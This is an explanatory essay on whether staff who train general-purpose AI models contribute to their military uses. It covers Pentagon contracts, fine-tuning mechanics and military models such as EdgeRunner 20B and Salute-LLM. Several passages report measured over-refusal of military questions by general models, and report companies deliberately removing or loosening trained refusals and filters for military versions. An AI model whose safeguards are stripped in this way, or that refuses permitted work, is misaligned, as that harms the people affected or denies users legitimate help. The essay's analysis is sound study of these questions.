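# Why contributors to general-purpose AI models cannot opt out of military applications: the argument and the replies

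## The argument, and the models and contracts it is about

A company trains a general-purpose AI model once, at great cost, and then sells it for nearly any kind of work with text, code or images. The models behind Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok have civilian customers all over the world, and now the United States military is a customer too. This creates a problem for employees who are glad to build the model but want no part in its military uses.

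Suppose an engineer who helps train such a model has made it better at reading long documents. The company has put her improvement into the base model, the large shared model from which it derives all its products. Her manager has offered her government projects, and she has declined every one. Then she learns from the news that the same model runs on a classified military network, where reading long documents is presumably as useful to an intelligence analyst as to a lawyer. This engineer is hypothetical, but a real researcher has voiced a similar worry. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an unnamed researcher at Google DeepMind, the unit that builds Gemini, who feared that "the things I've pushed to improve" might now help to harm people. The researcher added that many colleagues did not know about Google's Pentagon deal because the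 company had never clearly told them.

The argument that the engineer has not really opted out goes like this:

1. A company derives its military versions from the same base model as its civilian products.
2. Pretraining (the first and broadest stage of training), alignment work (making the model behave as intended) and evaluation (testing it) improve that base model.
3. People who do this work therefore contribute to every version, military ones included.
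4. Declining government projects leaves that contribution in place.
5. Declining therefore gives little real separation from military use.

Steps 1 and 2 are engineering claims that someone with access to a company's training records could check. Step 3 is also technical, but an improvement to the base model reaches a military version only if it survives whatever the company does to the model for that customer. Step 4 follows from step 3 with little room for dispute. Step 5 is the moral claim, and it needs the unstated premise that adding to a model which others use for war already ties a person to that use. Someone who thinks that intentions matter most, or that responsibility lies with whoever gives the orders, can accept the first four steps and reject the fifth.

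"Opting out" is also ambiguous. It can mean declining an assignment to a government project, whatever happens to the rest of one's work, or ending one's contribution to the model that military customers use. The contract documents behind The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* include a February 2026 amendment under which OpenAI embeds its own engineers with the military, including at combatant commands. An OpenAI employee who refuses such a posting has declined an assignment, but the colleague who goes instead still brings a model that the first employee may have helped to train.

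DeepMind's British staff made a demand with the same ambiguity in May 2026, when they sought recognition for two unions. They asked for an "individual right to refuse to contribute to projects on moral grounds", according to AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). That right would be enough if a weapons contract had its own team, because staff could decline to join it. But Gemini is a general-purpose model, so anyone who didn't want to contribute to its military uses would have to refuse to work on Gemini at all.

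### How a company makes and sells a model

A model starts as billions of random numbers, called weights. In pretraining, software feeds it very large amounts of text, code and images and adjusts the weights whenever the model predicts the next piece badly. The model gains most of its general knowledge and skill this way. In post-training, engineers then shape how it follows instructions, reasons, uses tools and declines requests. A good deal of alignment work happens at this stage.

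Along the way, evaluators test what the model can do and how it behaves, and the company uses their results in deciding whether to release it or train it further. An evaluator may never change the model's weights. Step 2 is therefore true of evaluation only in a looser sense, since the improvement comes from what other people do with the results.

The company then makes versions of the trained model. Often these share the same weights and differ in their filters, which are separate programs that block certain requests or answers. Sometimes the company fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialised set of data. The Pentagon has shown interest in customised models of its own, including some with "minimal refusal rates" (The Intercept, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026). OpenAI and the Pentagon both say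 that this wording never got beyond a draft.

How a model is delivered also matters. Most customers send their requests over the internet to computers run by the company or a cloud provider. A classified network has no such open connection, so somebody has to install the model inside it. In May 2025, Google Cloud announced that its air-gapped appliance, hardware that works without a link to outside networks, had clearance for secret military data, and that customers could run Gemini at that level and at Top Secret, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*. The engineer who trained the model cannot see what happens there. If a model is open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes its weights, any army can download it without a contract.

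### From drone video to a model for everything

The choice was simpler in 2018, when Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone surveillance footage as part of targeting. The system was purpose-built for a known customer and a known task, so a Google engineer who stayed off it could fairly say that other people were doing the targeting work. Google's part in the programme ended when it let the contract lapse after a staff protest.

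Google still treats purpose-built weapons work differently from supplying a general-purpose model. In February 2026, after an internal ethics review, it dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest for drone swarms. About two months later, it signed a classified deal for Gemini. The Next Web reported both decisions and doubted that this distinction means much on a classified network. The distinction does matter to some employees, because the withdrawal spared anyone who might have had to build the swarm, but it didn't keep the people who build Gemini from contributing to military work.

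Eight years ago a company had to build something for Maven, but it can now supply the programme with a model that it also sells to customers such as accountants. Maven now runs on software from the contractor Palantir. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September 2026 that Maven's users had tried newer versions of ChatGPT and liked them, and had found Grok faster.

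The companies do somewhat more than supply models. Papers that The Intercept obtained show that the Pentagon's 2025 contracts with four AI companies provide for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems, with information going both ways. However, the DeepMind researcher pointed out to Nolan that models like Gemini are currently too slow and too large to run aboard something like a drone. For now, that limits them to supporting tasks, such as sifting intelligence or helping to plan.

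### The agreements for classified networks

In July 2025, the Pentagon's office for digital technology and AI (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies built prototypes, which became the basis of the tools now on classified networks.

The War Department (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) announced its current list of suppliers on 1 May 2026 in a press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. The agreements are with SpaceX (which now includes xAI, the maker of Grok), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. They cover networks at Impact Level 6, which handle secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official label for more sensitive ones. Oracle joined some hours after the first announcement, and a spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that some of the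 companies were still settling details.

Of the eight companies, the argument applies most directly to staff at Google, OpenAI and xAI, who build general-purpose models that the military demonstrably uses. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle matter here largely as owners of the data centres on which models run, and Reflection had not publicly released a model when Senator Warren (2026) wrote to the US Secretary of Defense about the deals in July. Anthropic is the only one of the four companies from 2025 that is missing. It had insisted on contract limits that the Pentagon rejected, and a federal appeals court upheld its exclusion in September 2026, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

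The companies agreed to "lawful operational use", a form of the any-lawful-use clause, which is a contract term that lets a government use a model for every purpose it considers lawful. *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of 'All Lawful Use'* (Allison-Hope and Levine, 2026) fairly presents the respectable case for this clause before attacking it. It holds that governments owe legal duties to their citizens and exist to serve the public, so the law should decide how they use a product, rather than the preferences of shareholders or wealthy founders.

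Allison-Hope and Levine, who both advise on human rights, raise three objections. National law can fall short of international human rights standards; the United States, for instance, has no federal privacy law. Governments can also signal that they do not intend to follow their own laws, and here they cite statements by the American president and defence secretary and the dismantling of Pentagon teams that worked to protect civilians. Finally, they argue that a company that grants the clause to the US government will find it harder to refuse other governments. For someone deciding whether to keep working on a base model, the second objection is probably the most serious, because the clause makes the law the only limit and the customer interprets the law in day-to-day use.

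The clause may also spread beyond the military. Draft rules from the General Services Administration, which handles much of the US government's purchasing, would require suppliers of AI to civilian agencies to grant an irrevocable licence "for any lawful Government purpose".

### What Google's contract permits

Google has not published its agreement. Most of what is publicly known about the wording comes from the news site The Information, and eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* repeats the main passages. The agreement lets the government use Gemini for any lawful purpose, but says that, without "appropriate human oversight and control", the government "should not" use it to watch the population at home en masse or in autonomous weapons, which covers choosing their targets. Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making",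 and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

Legal experts told Nolan that the passage on surveillance and weapons places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Their reading seems better than the BBC's, which, as relayed by EconoTimes, described the passage as imposing limits. The passage sounds like a prohibition, but "should not" states an expectation, and Google has given up any veto it could use to enforce it. Even taken at face value, the passage allows target selection under "appropriate" human oversight, without defining "appropriate". The duty to adjust filters, however, does bind Google. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, took this to mean that Google has to remove any safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful.

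That leaves the law to restrain the Pentagon, and the law is loose on both autonomous weapons and surveillance. Warren noted that no statute forbids lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's own directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and she asked whether the department planned to change even that. Legal experts told Nolan that current law lets agencies buy Americans' data from commercial brokers and run it through AI systems.

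OpenAI's terms look somewhat stricter. The company says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Bullock thought its contract gave some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance, but he cautioned that OpenAI had released only a small part of the text, so other provisions might undo the guarantee. The public knows even less about the remaining companies' terms, and Warren had to ask whether all eight had signed the same ones.

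Google was still defending its position in October 2026, after two researchers had resigned. It told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its acceptable-use policies and its AI principles, which call for human oversight and respect for international law. Such reviews are useful, but they do not give Google control over what a customer does with the model after signing.

### Unclassified use

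By number of users, the best-documented military use of these models is office work. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI on unclassified systems, opened in December 2025 with Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that ChatGPT Mil and a version of Grok were added on 31 August 2026, both cleared for sensitive but unclassified data. The Pentagon presents ChatGPT Mil as "a familiar commercial experience" for planning, policy, logistics and administration, and its uses include filling out travel forms. The platform had drawn 1.3 million people by May. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports that more than two million people used the platform in a single week in September.

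Targeting and processing travel forms are both military applications in the broad sense, but many people who would refuse to work on targeting have no objection to travel forms. An engineer who improves the base model cannot limit her improvement to one of these uses. If she makes the model better at reading long documents, it gets better at this for both the clerk and the targeting cell.

### Where people dispute the argument

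One reply is a technical objection to the first three steps. A company may retrain, filter or replace so much of a model when making a military version that little of any one person's work remains. Another is that contributors bear little responsibility even though they contributed, since each person's share is tiny, a replacement would have done the same work, and other people choose the targets. Those who make the last reply accept much of both the contribution and the responsibility but defend staying, because armed forces will use these models anyway and may do less harm with one that careful people have aligned and tested.

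## What a military version takes from pretraining

How much of an engineer's work reaches the armed forces depends on how the military version is made. Four methods are common: the company puts the same weights behind a different interface, the customer connects the model to its own documents and tools, the company fine-tunes the model for the customer, or, if the weights are public, an outside firm downloads and fine-tunes them. All four start with what the base model learned in pretraining, so the technical objection works only if the later additions replace much of it.

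### Unchanged weights

ChatGPT Mil, the version on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, seems to be the simplest kind. TechRadar described it as slightly different from other versions of ChatGPT, but the differences it reported are outside the model's weights. Military staff use it through GenAI.mil, it runs on government cloud computers, and the terms allow all lawful uses. If nothing else has changed, this version keeps everything the model learned in pretraining, and the company and the Pentagon add access control, hosting and perhaps different filters.

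They also add a delay. The launch followed months of security testing, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). Military users may therefore have an older model than the one the company's engineers are working on. Someone who joined the company last month has probably contributed nothing to ChatGPT Mil yet, though a later update may include her work.

Conversion is cheap because the models are so general. Hickey (2024), who worked at OpenAI, argued in *The GPT Dilemma* that people can move such a model from one field to another at little cost, for instance from customer support to intelligence analysis. The remaining costs he listed are research for the particular military use, combining the model with military hardware, testing, and making it work with existing defence systems. These can be large, but none of them requires repeating pretraining.

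When a customer attaches its own documents, the weights still don't change. Search software finds relevant passages in the customer's files and adds them to the prompt, and the model uses them to write an answer. The customer can also connect tools, so that the model can query a database or fill in a form. A model set up to carry out several such steps is usually called an agent. A July 2026 photograph published by Nextgov shows an Air Force captain from the Pentagon's AI office teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents. In these versions the facts often come from the customer, but the model's ability to read them and decide what to do next comes from the developer's training.

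An engineer's work on making a general-purpose model better at reading long documents may matter more in military use than in an ordinary chat. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025), who work for the military AI company EdgeRunner AI, estimated typical workloads. They assumed that a plain question comes with about 11,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of input, including 2,000 from retrieved documents. For an agent doing research, such as preparing an intelligence briefing, they assumed about 627,000 tokens over 15 calls to the model, or roughly 42,000 for the model to read at each call.

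### What fine-tuning changes

Developers probably fine-tune models for the Pentagon too, though there is little public evidence. The contract papers that The Intercept obtained required OpenAI to deliver "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets". OpenAI and the Pentagon say that this document was a draft, but the agreement OpenAI signed on 27 February 2026 has the same heading, with the text below it blacked out. "Refinement" could mean further training or just better instructions and filters. The companies' 2025 contracts also allow them to receive benchmark datasets for military uses, which they could train or test models on.

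What such training does to a model is easier to describe. A language model consists mostly of matrices, which are grids of numbers. Let W₀ be one of these grids at the end of pretraining. Fine-tuning nudges the numbers after each batch of examples, so the grid ends up as

W = W₀ + ΔW

where ΔW is the sum of all the nudges. In full fine-tuning every number can move, so ΔW is as large a grid as W₀. The moves themselves are usually small, because large ones destroy what the model already knows.

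FitzGerald and colleagues saw this happen in more than forty training runs. The learning rate sets the size of each nudge, and they got their best results with a rate of one millionth or less. In two runs that were otherwise alike, the one with the lower rate made about 35% more errors on infantry questions than the company's final model, and the one with a rate ten times higher made about 515% more. Moving further from the base model made the result worse even at the military subject they were training it on.

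A cheaper method is low-rank adaptation, which Hu and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). It freezes W₀ and builds the update from two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has m rows and n columns, B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The rank, r, is small. At rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row, and each entry of BA is one number from the column multiplied by one from the row. At rank 16, BA is the sum of sixteen such grids. B usually starts as all zeros, so at first the new version behaves exactly like the base model. After training, the engineer can permanently add BA to W₀, and *BaLoRA* (2026) notes that the merged model takes no extra computation to run.

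An 8,192 by 8,192 matrix has about 67.1 million entries. At rank 16, B and A have 131,072 entries each, so the fine-tuner trains 262,144 numbers, or about 0.4% of the original count. Hu and colleagues cut the number of trainable parameters (weights) in GPT-3, which has 175 billion, by a factor of 10,000 by using smaller ranks and leaving many of the matrices unchanged. On the models they tested, the results matched or beat those of full fine-tuning.

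The 0.4% figure refers to the number of independent adjustments. Because BA fills the whole grid, these adjustments can slightly shift nearly all of the 67.1 million entries. According to *Train Small, Infer Large* (2025), the method is based on the idea that adapting a pretrained model to a specific task seems to need changes in only a few independent directions. That would make sense if pretraining had already produced most of the skills the task requires.

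The difference in computing work is larger still. A common rule puts the cost of training at

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

with roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four to work out the corrections. Fine-tuning a model of 100 billion parameters on 1 billion tokens then takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁹, or 6 × 10²⁰ operations. If the pretraining run took 10²⁵, the fine-tuning adds 0.006%. Low-rank adaptation saves perhaps a third of that, because every token must still pass through the frozen weights.

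Compute measures how much arithmetic the machines did, so pretraining's 99.994% share of it doesn't mean that pretraining deserves 99.994% of the credit or the blame. A small amount of extra training can decide whether a product is useful. If an army won't buy a model that garbles its abbreviations, a short course of training on abbreviations secures the sale. A good deal of pretraining also goes into abilities that no soldier needs, such as imitating Elizabethan prose (an example that FitzGerald and colleagues use themselves). Compute is an even worse measure of blame, which also depends on what people knew and intended. Someone who fine-tunes a model to pick targets knows what the work is for, even if the training takes little compute.

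### Two models fine-tuned on military material

Test scores are better evidence of usefulness. EdgeRunner AI built its model from gpt-oss-20b. This is the smaller of two open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025, according to AFP's *OpenAI releases free, downloadable models in competition catch-up* (2025). EdgeRunner wanted a model that runs on a soldier's laptop, partly because wartime networks can fail. It used other language models to turn military documents into 1.6 million training records, mostly questions with answers, and then fine-tuned all of gpt-oss-20b's weights on them.

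The company compared the result with GPT-5, then one of the best models, on four tests of its own. The tests had 180 questions on infantry and related fields, 446 on combat medicine, 142 on cyber operations and 5,000 on general military knowledge. Three US Army officers checked the questions, except for the cyber ones, which a former Army expert wrote from scratch. Another language model graded the answers. The company ran each test at three settings for how long the models reason, which made twelve comparisons. FitzGerald and colleagues counted three wins for their model, two losses and seven ties.

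The paper's subtitle calls this "military task parity", which somewhat overstates the result. A tie here means only that the test could not distinguish the two models. At the medium setting, EdgeRunner's small model made 39% more errors than GPT-5 on the cyber questions, but this still counted as a tie because there were so few questions. The result on the 5,000 general questions is more reliable, with EdgeRunner's model making about 5% fewer errors than GPT-5 at the same setting.

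EdgeRunner also compared the model with its own base, gpt-oss-20b, on six tests of general ability such as science, mathematics and following instructions. It found no significant difference in 17 of 18 comparisons, and in the other (school mathematics with little reasoning) the fine-tuned model did worse. Fine-tuning therefore left the general skills from OpenAI's training almost intact. But the company published no score for gpt-oss-20b on the military tests, so its results don't show how much the 1.6 million records added. FitzGerald and colleagues say they aimed to add knowledge rather than improve reasoning, and training on machine-written examples of reasoning made the results worse. EdgeRunner's product therefore gets its reasoning largely from OpenAI.

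In *SALUTE*, Park, In and colleagues (2026) published the missing comparison for a different model. They come from two South Korean universities and the defence company Hanwha Systems, which provided almost all of the funding. They started from Qwen3-8B-Base, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Alibaba that had been pretrained but not given the usual post-training. They first trained it on about 107 million tokens of public US military doctrine and government documents, then on 255,000 military questions with answers, mixed with general examples, and finally on pairs of better and worse answers. By the rule above, the first stage took only about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations.

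Their test has 973 multiple-choice questions with four options and 2,638 questions that require written answers, which another model graded. The table gives the main scores from Park and colleagues.

| Model | Military fine-tuning | Multiple choice (% correct) | Written answers (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | None | 72.0 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, with Alibaba's own post-training | None | 77.3 | 55.2 |
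| Salute-LLM, the finished military model | Yes | 86.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-30B, a larger general model | None | 78.1 | 62.8 |
| GPT-5 | None | 92.2 | 72.3 |

Guessing would get 25% of the multiple-choice questions right. The base model scored 47 points above that before any specialized military training, and the finished model scored 61 points above it. So about three quarters of the military model's advantage over guessing came from the base model. But fine-tuning also raised the small model's score above that of a general model almost four times its size.

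The last row is probably the most relevant to staff at OpenAI, Google or xAI, since these companies sell large models to the Pentagon. GPT-5 beat the specialised model by six points without any of this training. Both scores may be somewhat too high. Park and colleagues made their training and test questions with the same software, although from different passages, so their model had already been trained on that style of question. GPT-5 helped to filter out bad questions, which may have removed some that it would have got wrong.

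The study also shows why nobody can divide such a result into fixed shares. Park and colleagues left out stages of the training in turn and measured the change in the multiple-choice score. Training on military documents added 6.5 points when it was the only addition to the base model, 4.8 points when training on questions and answers followed, and 1.4 points when preference training came after that as well. The gain from the military documents depended on what the model learned from other people's data. An engineer who asks what percentage of a military version is hers has the same difficulty, even if she can see all the records.

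### Open weights in a drone-swarm trial

The people at Alibaba who trained Qwen had no say in whether a South Korean defence company paid to train it further on American doctrine. Park and colleagues do not intend their model for real operations and plan to release it for research only. But other users of open weights have operations in mind. US forces and contractors are interested in OpenAI's open models because they can customise them and run them offline, according to the summary of a WIRED article in CSET's *OpenAI’s Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025).

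One such use came close to weapons. In January 2026 the Pentagon opened the drone-swarm contest from which Google withdrew. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* describes a six-month competition run by the Defense Innovation Unit and a new group for autonomous warfare under US Special Operations Command. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI had partnered with two of the companies the Pentagon selected. OpenAI's technology would turn a commander's spoken orders into digital instructions. Two of the sources said it would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targeting.

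StartupTalky's *OpenAI Selected for Voice-Control Technology in US Drone Swarm Challenge* reports that OpenAI did not submit its own bid and would supply only the open version of its model. The contestants could have gone ahead without anyone at OpenAI agreeing, because the weights were publicly available, but the company knew about the trial and reportedly offered to help with installation. Individual employees had less say. Someone who had helped train the open model months earlier could decline to help install it, but could not remove her work from the weights.

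Her colleagues on OpenAI's larger, closed models may not have contributed to an open-weight model, because it can come from a separate training run. In that case, they contributed only if their data, code or methods were also used in that run. They would have to find this out to know whether they had a part in the swarm trial.

OpenAI told Bloomberg that any use of its open models in the trial must comply with its usage policy. Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years and left the company in June 2025, doubts in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* that this settles much. She thinks the policy can be read in at least two ways. One reading counts a voice interface as helping to build a weapon if it is part of a chain of steps that ends in killing, while another judges the model apart from the system around it. She compares OpenAI's position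 with Google's in 2018, when the company called its object detection for Project Maven "non-offensive". Her objection is a good one against the company's assurances, because a translator of orders is part of a weapon system if commanders use it to direct the weapons, even though other software flies the drones.

### Where the base model contributes little

The language model is probably a small part of the swarm. Electronic interference on a battlefield can cut the drones off from their operator, so each one needs a good deal of processing power on board and must act partly on its own (DroneDJ, 2026). Other software handles flying, keeping formation and recognising objects. The language model lets the commander give orders without a keyboard or a menu, which is useful but presumably not what makes a swarm dangerous.

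OpenAI's 2024 partnership with the weapons maker Anduril divides the work in a similar way. According to Defense One (2024), Anduril's Lattice network gathers data from the field, and OpenAI's model was to help turn that data into information operators can use to assess drone threats. The model depends on the sensors and the network for its data and comes in at the last step, though a hurried operator may rely on that step most.

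Purpose-built vision systems may take nothing from a language model. If engineers train a small network on labelled drone footage, as in the early days of Maven, the people who built ChatGPT or Gemini contributed nothing to it unless the engineers started from an OpenAI or Google image model. In August 2026 the New York Times reported on fully autonomous drones that run machine-learning software on Nvidia chips. The Intercept, citing that report, connected the drones to OpenAI and Anthropic only through Nvidia, their shared chip supplier. Such stories don't by themselves show that pretraining staff contributed to the drones.

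When an analyst puts a secret report into the prompt, the model reads it with the same skills from pretraining that it uses on a public one. Pretraining on public text cannot provide secret facts, such as a particular submarine's location, and Park and colleagues concede that their own model covers classified procedures poorly. The customer must supply that information.

A military developer could avoid using a general-purpose model's weights by pretraining its own model. FitzGerald and colleagues say that EdgeRunner is experimenting with pretraining on its own large military corpus and studying models as small as half a billion parameters. If it trained one of these from scratch, the model would contain none of OpenAI's weights, and OpenAI's engineers would have contributed at most their published methods. The model would also have to learn from EdgeRunner's documents much of what gpt-oss-20b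 had already learned before the company downloaded it.

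## What a military version keeps of alignment and evaluation work

What a model learned in pretraining normally survives into the military version, because no customer wants it to lose its English or its knowledge of geography. Alignment work is less certain to survive, because it includes training the model not to do some things that a soldier's job requires. A bomb-disposal officer, for example, needs a model that will explain how a particular roadside bomb works.

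Alignment staff train a model to follow instructions, use tools, refuse harmful requests, and be honest without being overconfident. They also build the filters and monitors that run alongside it. Because training changes the weights, a military version that uses the same weights keeps the effects of that training unless someone retrains it. The filters and monitors are separate from the weights, so the military version has them only if someone installs them.

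Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, whose legal fight with the Pentagon put on record details that competitors keep private. Many of these details appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Although Anthropic later lost in an appeals court, the Pentagon did not dispute the technical facts used here.

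### Following instructions and using tools

After pretraining alone, a model only continues text. Given a question, it may answer or it may produce more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training data. Post-training teaches it to answer, keep to a requested format, and call tools in exactly the form they accept. No military customer would want to lose these abilities, because an agent that prepares an intelligence briefing in 15 steps has to follow its instructions at every step.

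Military fine-tuning seems to leave it alone, since EdgeRunner's model followed instructions about as well as its base did.

Anthropic also built on its ordinary training. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes a "custom fine-tuned version of Claude developed for classified networks", which is probably the clearest public evidence that a leading company fine-tunes models for the Pentagon. Anthropic's announcement of these models, called Claude Gov, lists a better understanding of intelligence and defence documents, more skill in languages that matter to security agencies, and better interpretation of cybersecurity data. These improvements add to a model that could already hold a conversation and use tools.

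The South Korean model Salute-LLM is an exception, because its makers started from Alibaba's pretrained weights and did the post-training themselves. Alibaba's pretraining staff therefore contributed to the model, while its alignment staff contributed little or nothing. This requires weights from before post-training, which American companies don't seem to supply to the Pentagon. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) expressly rules out providing "non-safety trained models".

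### How often ordinary models refuse military questions

Refusals are the part of alignment work that a military customer is most likely to want changed. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) of EdgeRunner measured refusals in 31 general-purpose models, using three sets of questions, in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*.

US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions without help from AI. The company had asked them for realistic, common requests that a model might classify as unsafe. It used one of OpenAI's open-weight models to generate another 1,047 questions on 62 subjects, such as geospatial intelligence and drone swarms. For the last set, it used three other models to write variations on the veterans' questions and kept the best 1,500.

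To score the replies, a program searched each one for phrases such as "I can't". When it found one, a separate language model judged whether the reply was a refusal for safety or policy reasons, a deflection (a vague answer or a change of subject), or an admission that the tested model lacked the information. Blank replies had their own category.

Of the 31 models, 23 refused more than half of the veterans' questions, and the median refusal rate was about 65%. The table shows results from FitzGerald and colleagues for some of these models and for EdgeRunner's military model. It leaves out the very few replies in which a model said it lacked information.

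| Model | Answered (%) | Deflected (%) | Blank (%) | Refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 6.2 | 1.4 | 25.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6 | 6.5 | 12.8 | 33.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 54.6 |
| Grok 4 | 42.1 | 12.8 | 0.0 | 45.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 60.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 87.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 95.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.0 |
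| EdgeRunner 20B (gpt-oss-20b with military fine-tuning) | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 96.7 |

These rates don't measure how often soldiers meet refusals in everyday use, because the veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse. The rates also depend heavily on how the questions are worded and how the model is set up. Cohere's Command R+ refused 81% of the veterans' questions but only 28% of the 1,047 machine-written ones. Grok 4.1 Fast refused 42% of the veterans' questions when it answered at once and 83% when it reasoned first. EdgeRunner sells military models and has an interest in showing that other companies' models refuse too much, but that interest would not easily explain the large gaps between models. The companies have since replaced most of these models.

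The last two rows of the table matter most for the argument. After EdgeRunner's military fine-tuning, gpt-oss-20b still refused almost exactly as often as before. The work of OpenAI's alignment staff had become part of a military product, though no one at EdgeRunner wanted it there. The company later deliberately removed most of these refusals, which slightly reduced the model's accuracy on other military tasks.

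A military version keeps the general-purpose model's refusals unless someone decides to change them. When the developer makes the military version itself, it can make that decision before delivery.

### Versions that refuse less

Anthropic chose to make its Claude Gov models refuse less. Its announcement said that they "refuse less when engaging with classified information". According to the complaint, they are also less prone to refuse requests about military operations and threat analysis.

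Refusals can also obstruct peaceful government work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. This was probably because the agency studies dangerous germs, and Claude has safeguards meant to stop people who want to poison others. According to the District Court, Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to solve the problem.

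Staff who shape Claude's values face a related uncertainty about how much of their work a military version keeps. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, describes the character Anthropic intends Claude to have, including honesty, good judgment and support for human oversight, and lists a few things Claude must never do. Anthropic uses the document in training, but the preface limits its scope to "mainline, general-access Claude models" and adds that some models for specialised uses "don't fully fit this constitution". The preface does not name Claude Gov, but it is an obvious candidate, since Anthropic built it for a single group of customers and made it refuse less. "Don't fully fit" also suggests that much of the document still applies to such models. An Anthropic researcher who wrote training examples about both honesty and weapons might find that a specialised model kept the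 honesty examples but dropped many of the weapons examples.

The Pentagon wanted OpenAI models that rarely refuse requests, but the available record doesn't show whether it got them. The Intercept obtained a contract document that defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models that are designed for national security uses and "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon call the document a draft, though The Intercept had asked only for final contracts. A government lawyer first confirmed that it was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours, after reporters had contacted OpenAI. The Pentagon had not produced the correct version when The Intercept published its report.

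Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably means little or no safeguarding. That may be too strong, since a company can train a model to help with intelligence reports but refuse to help with nerve agents. Claude Gov refuses less, but it may still refuse some requests. Outsiders can't tell how far such a change goes without the final text or a test of the delivered model.

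An alignment researcher may have contributed indirectly to a military version of a model even if the company removes the refusals they trained into it. Teaching a model to decline one kind of request while accepting a similar one takes methods for drawing fine distinctions, and the same methods are useful for changing which requests the model declines.

### Honesty and calibration

A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when its stated confidence is 80%. Intelligence analysts need calibration at least as much as lawyers do, because a model that confidently invents details about who is inside a building can get people killed. None of the changes that companies have described for military customers targets honesty, so training for calibration and honesty probably survives for the most part.

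There is little direct evidence on whether military fine-tuning makes a model less honest. EdgeRunner's general tests included TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about popular misconceptions in areas such as health and law, and military fine-tuning made no significant difference to the scores. But a model that answers these questions correctly can still give confident, unfounded answers to other questions.

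The refusal study also happens to test bluffing. Many of its 1,047 machine-written questions have no answer because they use invented terms or leave out something essential. One asks about the weaknesses of an aircraft carrier's electronic equipment without saying which carrier. A well-calibrated model should often reply that it lacks the information. None of the 31 general models did so for more than about 12% of the questions, but many refused on safety grounds, so it is unclear what they would otherwise have said. A larger military model, which EdgeRunner had fine-tuned from one by the French company Mistral, answered 68% of the questions and said that it lacked information for 2%, by FitzGerald and colleagues' count. Some of those answers may have pointed out the problem in words that the search for refusal phrases missed. Even so, a military version may inherit calibration that was not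 very good to begin with.

### Filters, monitors and "API access"

Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave no response to 13% of the veterans' questions, which FitzGerald and colleagues attribute to filters outside the model. They think someone preparing a military deployment could remove these filters fairly easily, but that trained behaviour is much harder to change.

Google has a duty to help adjust its "safety settings and filters," but the word "settings" is vague. If it means only the software around Gemini, the model's trained refusals could remain in place. If it includes further training, a Gemini researcher who works on refusals has no assurance that the military version will keep them.

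Monitoring also requires that somebody be able to see the results. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called Google's deal "shameful" in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), and later left the company over the deal. He has said that managers reassured staff that the Pentagon would get only "API access" to Gemini. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another. When an ordinary business uses Gemini this way, its requests go to Google's computers, so Google can scan them and cut off a customer who breaks the rules.

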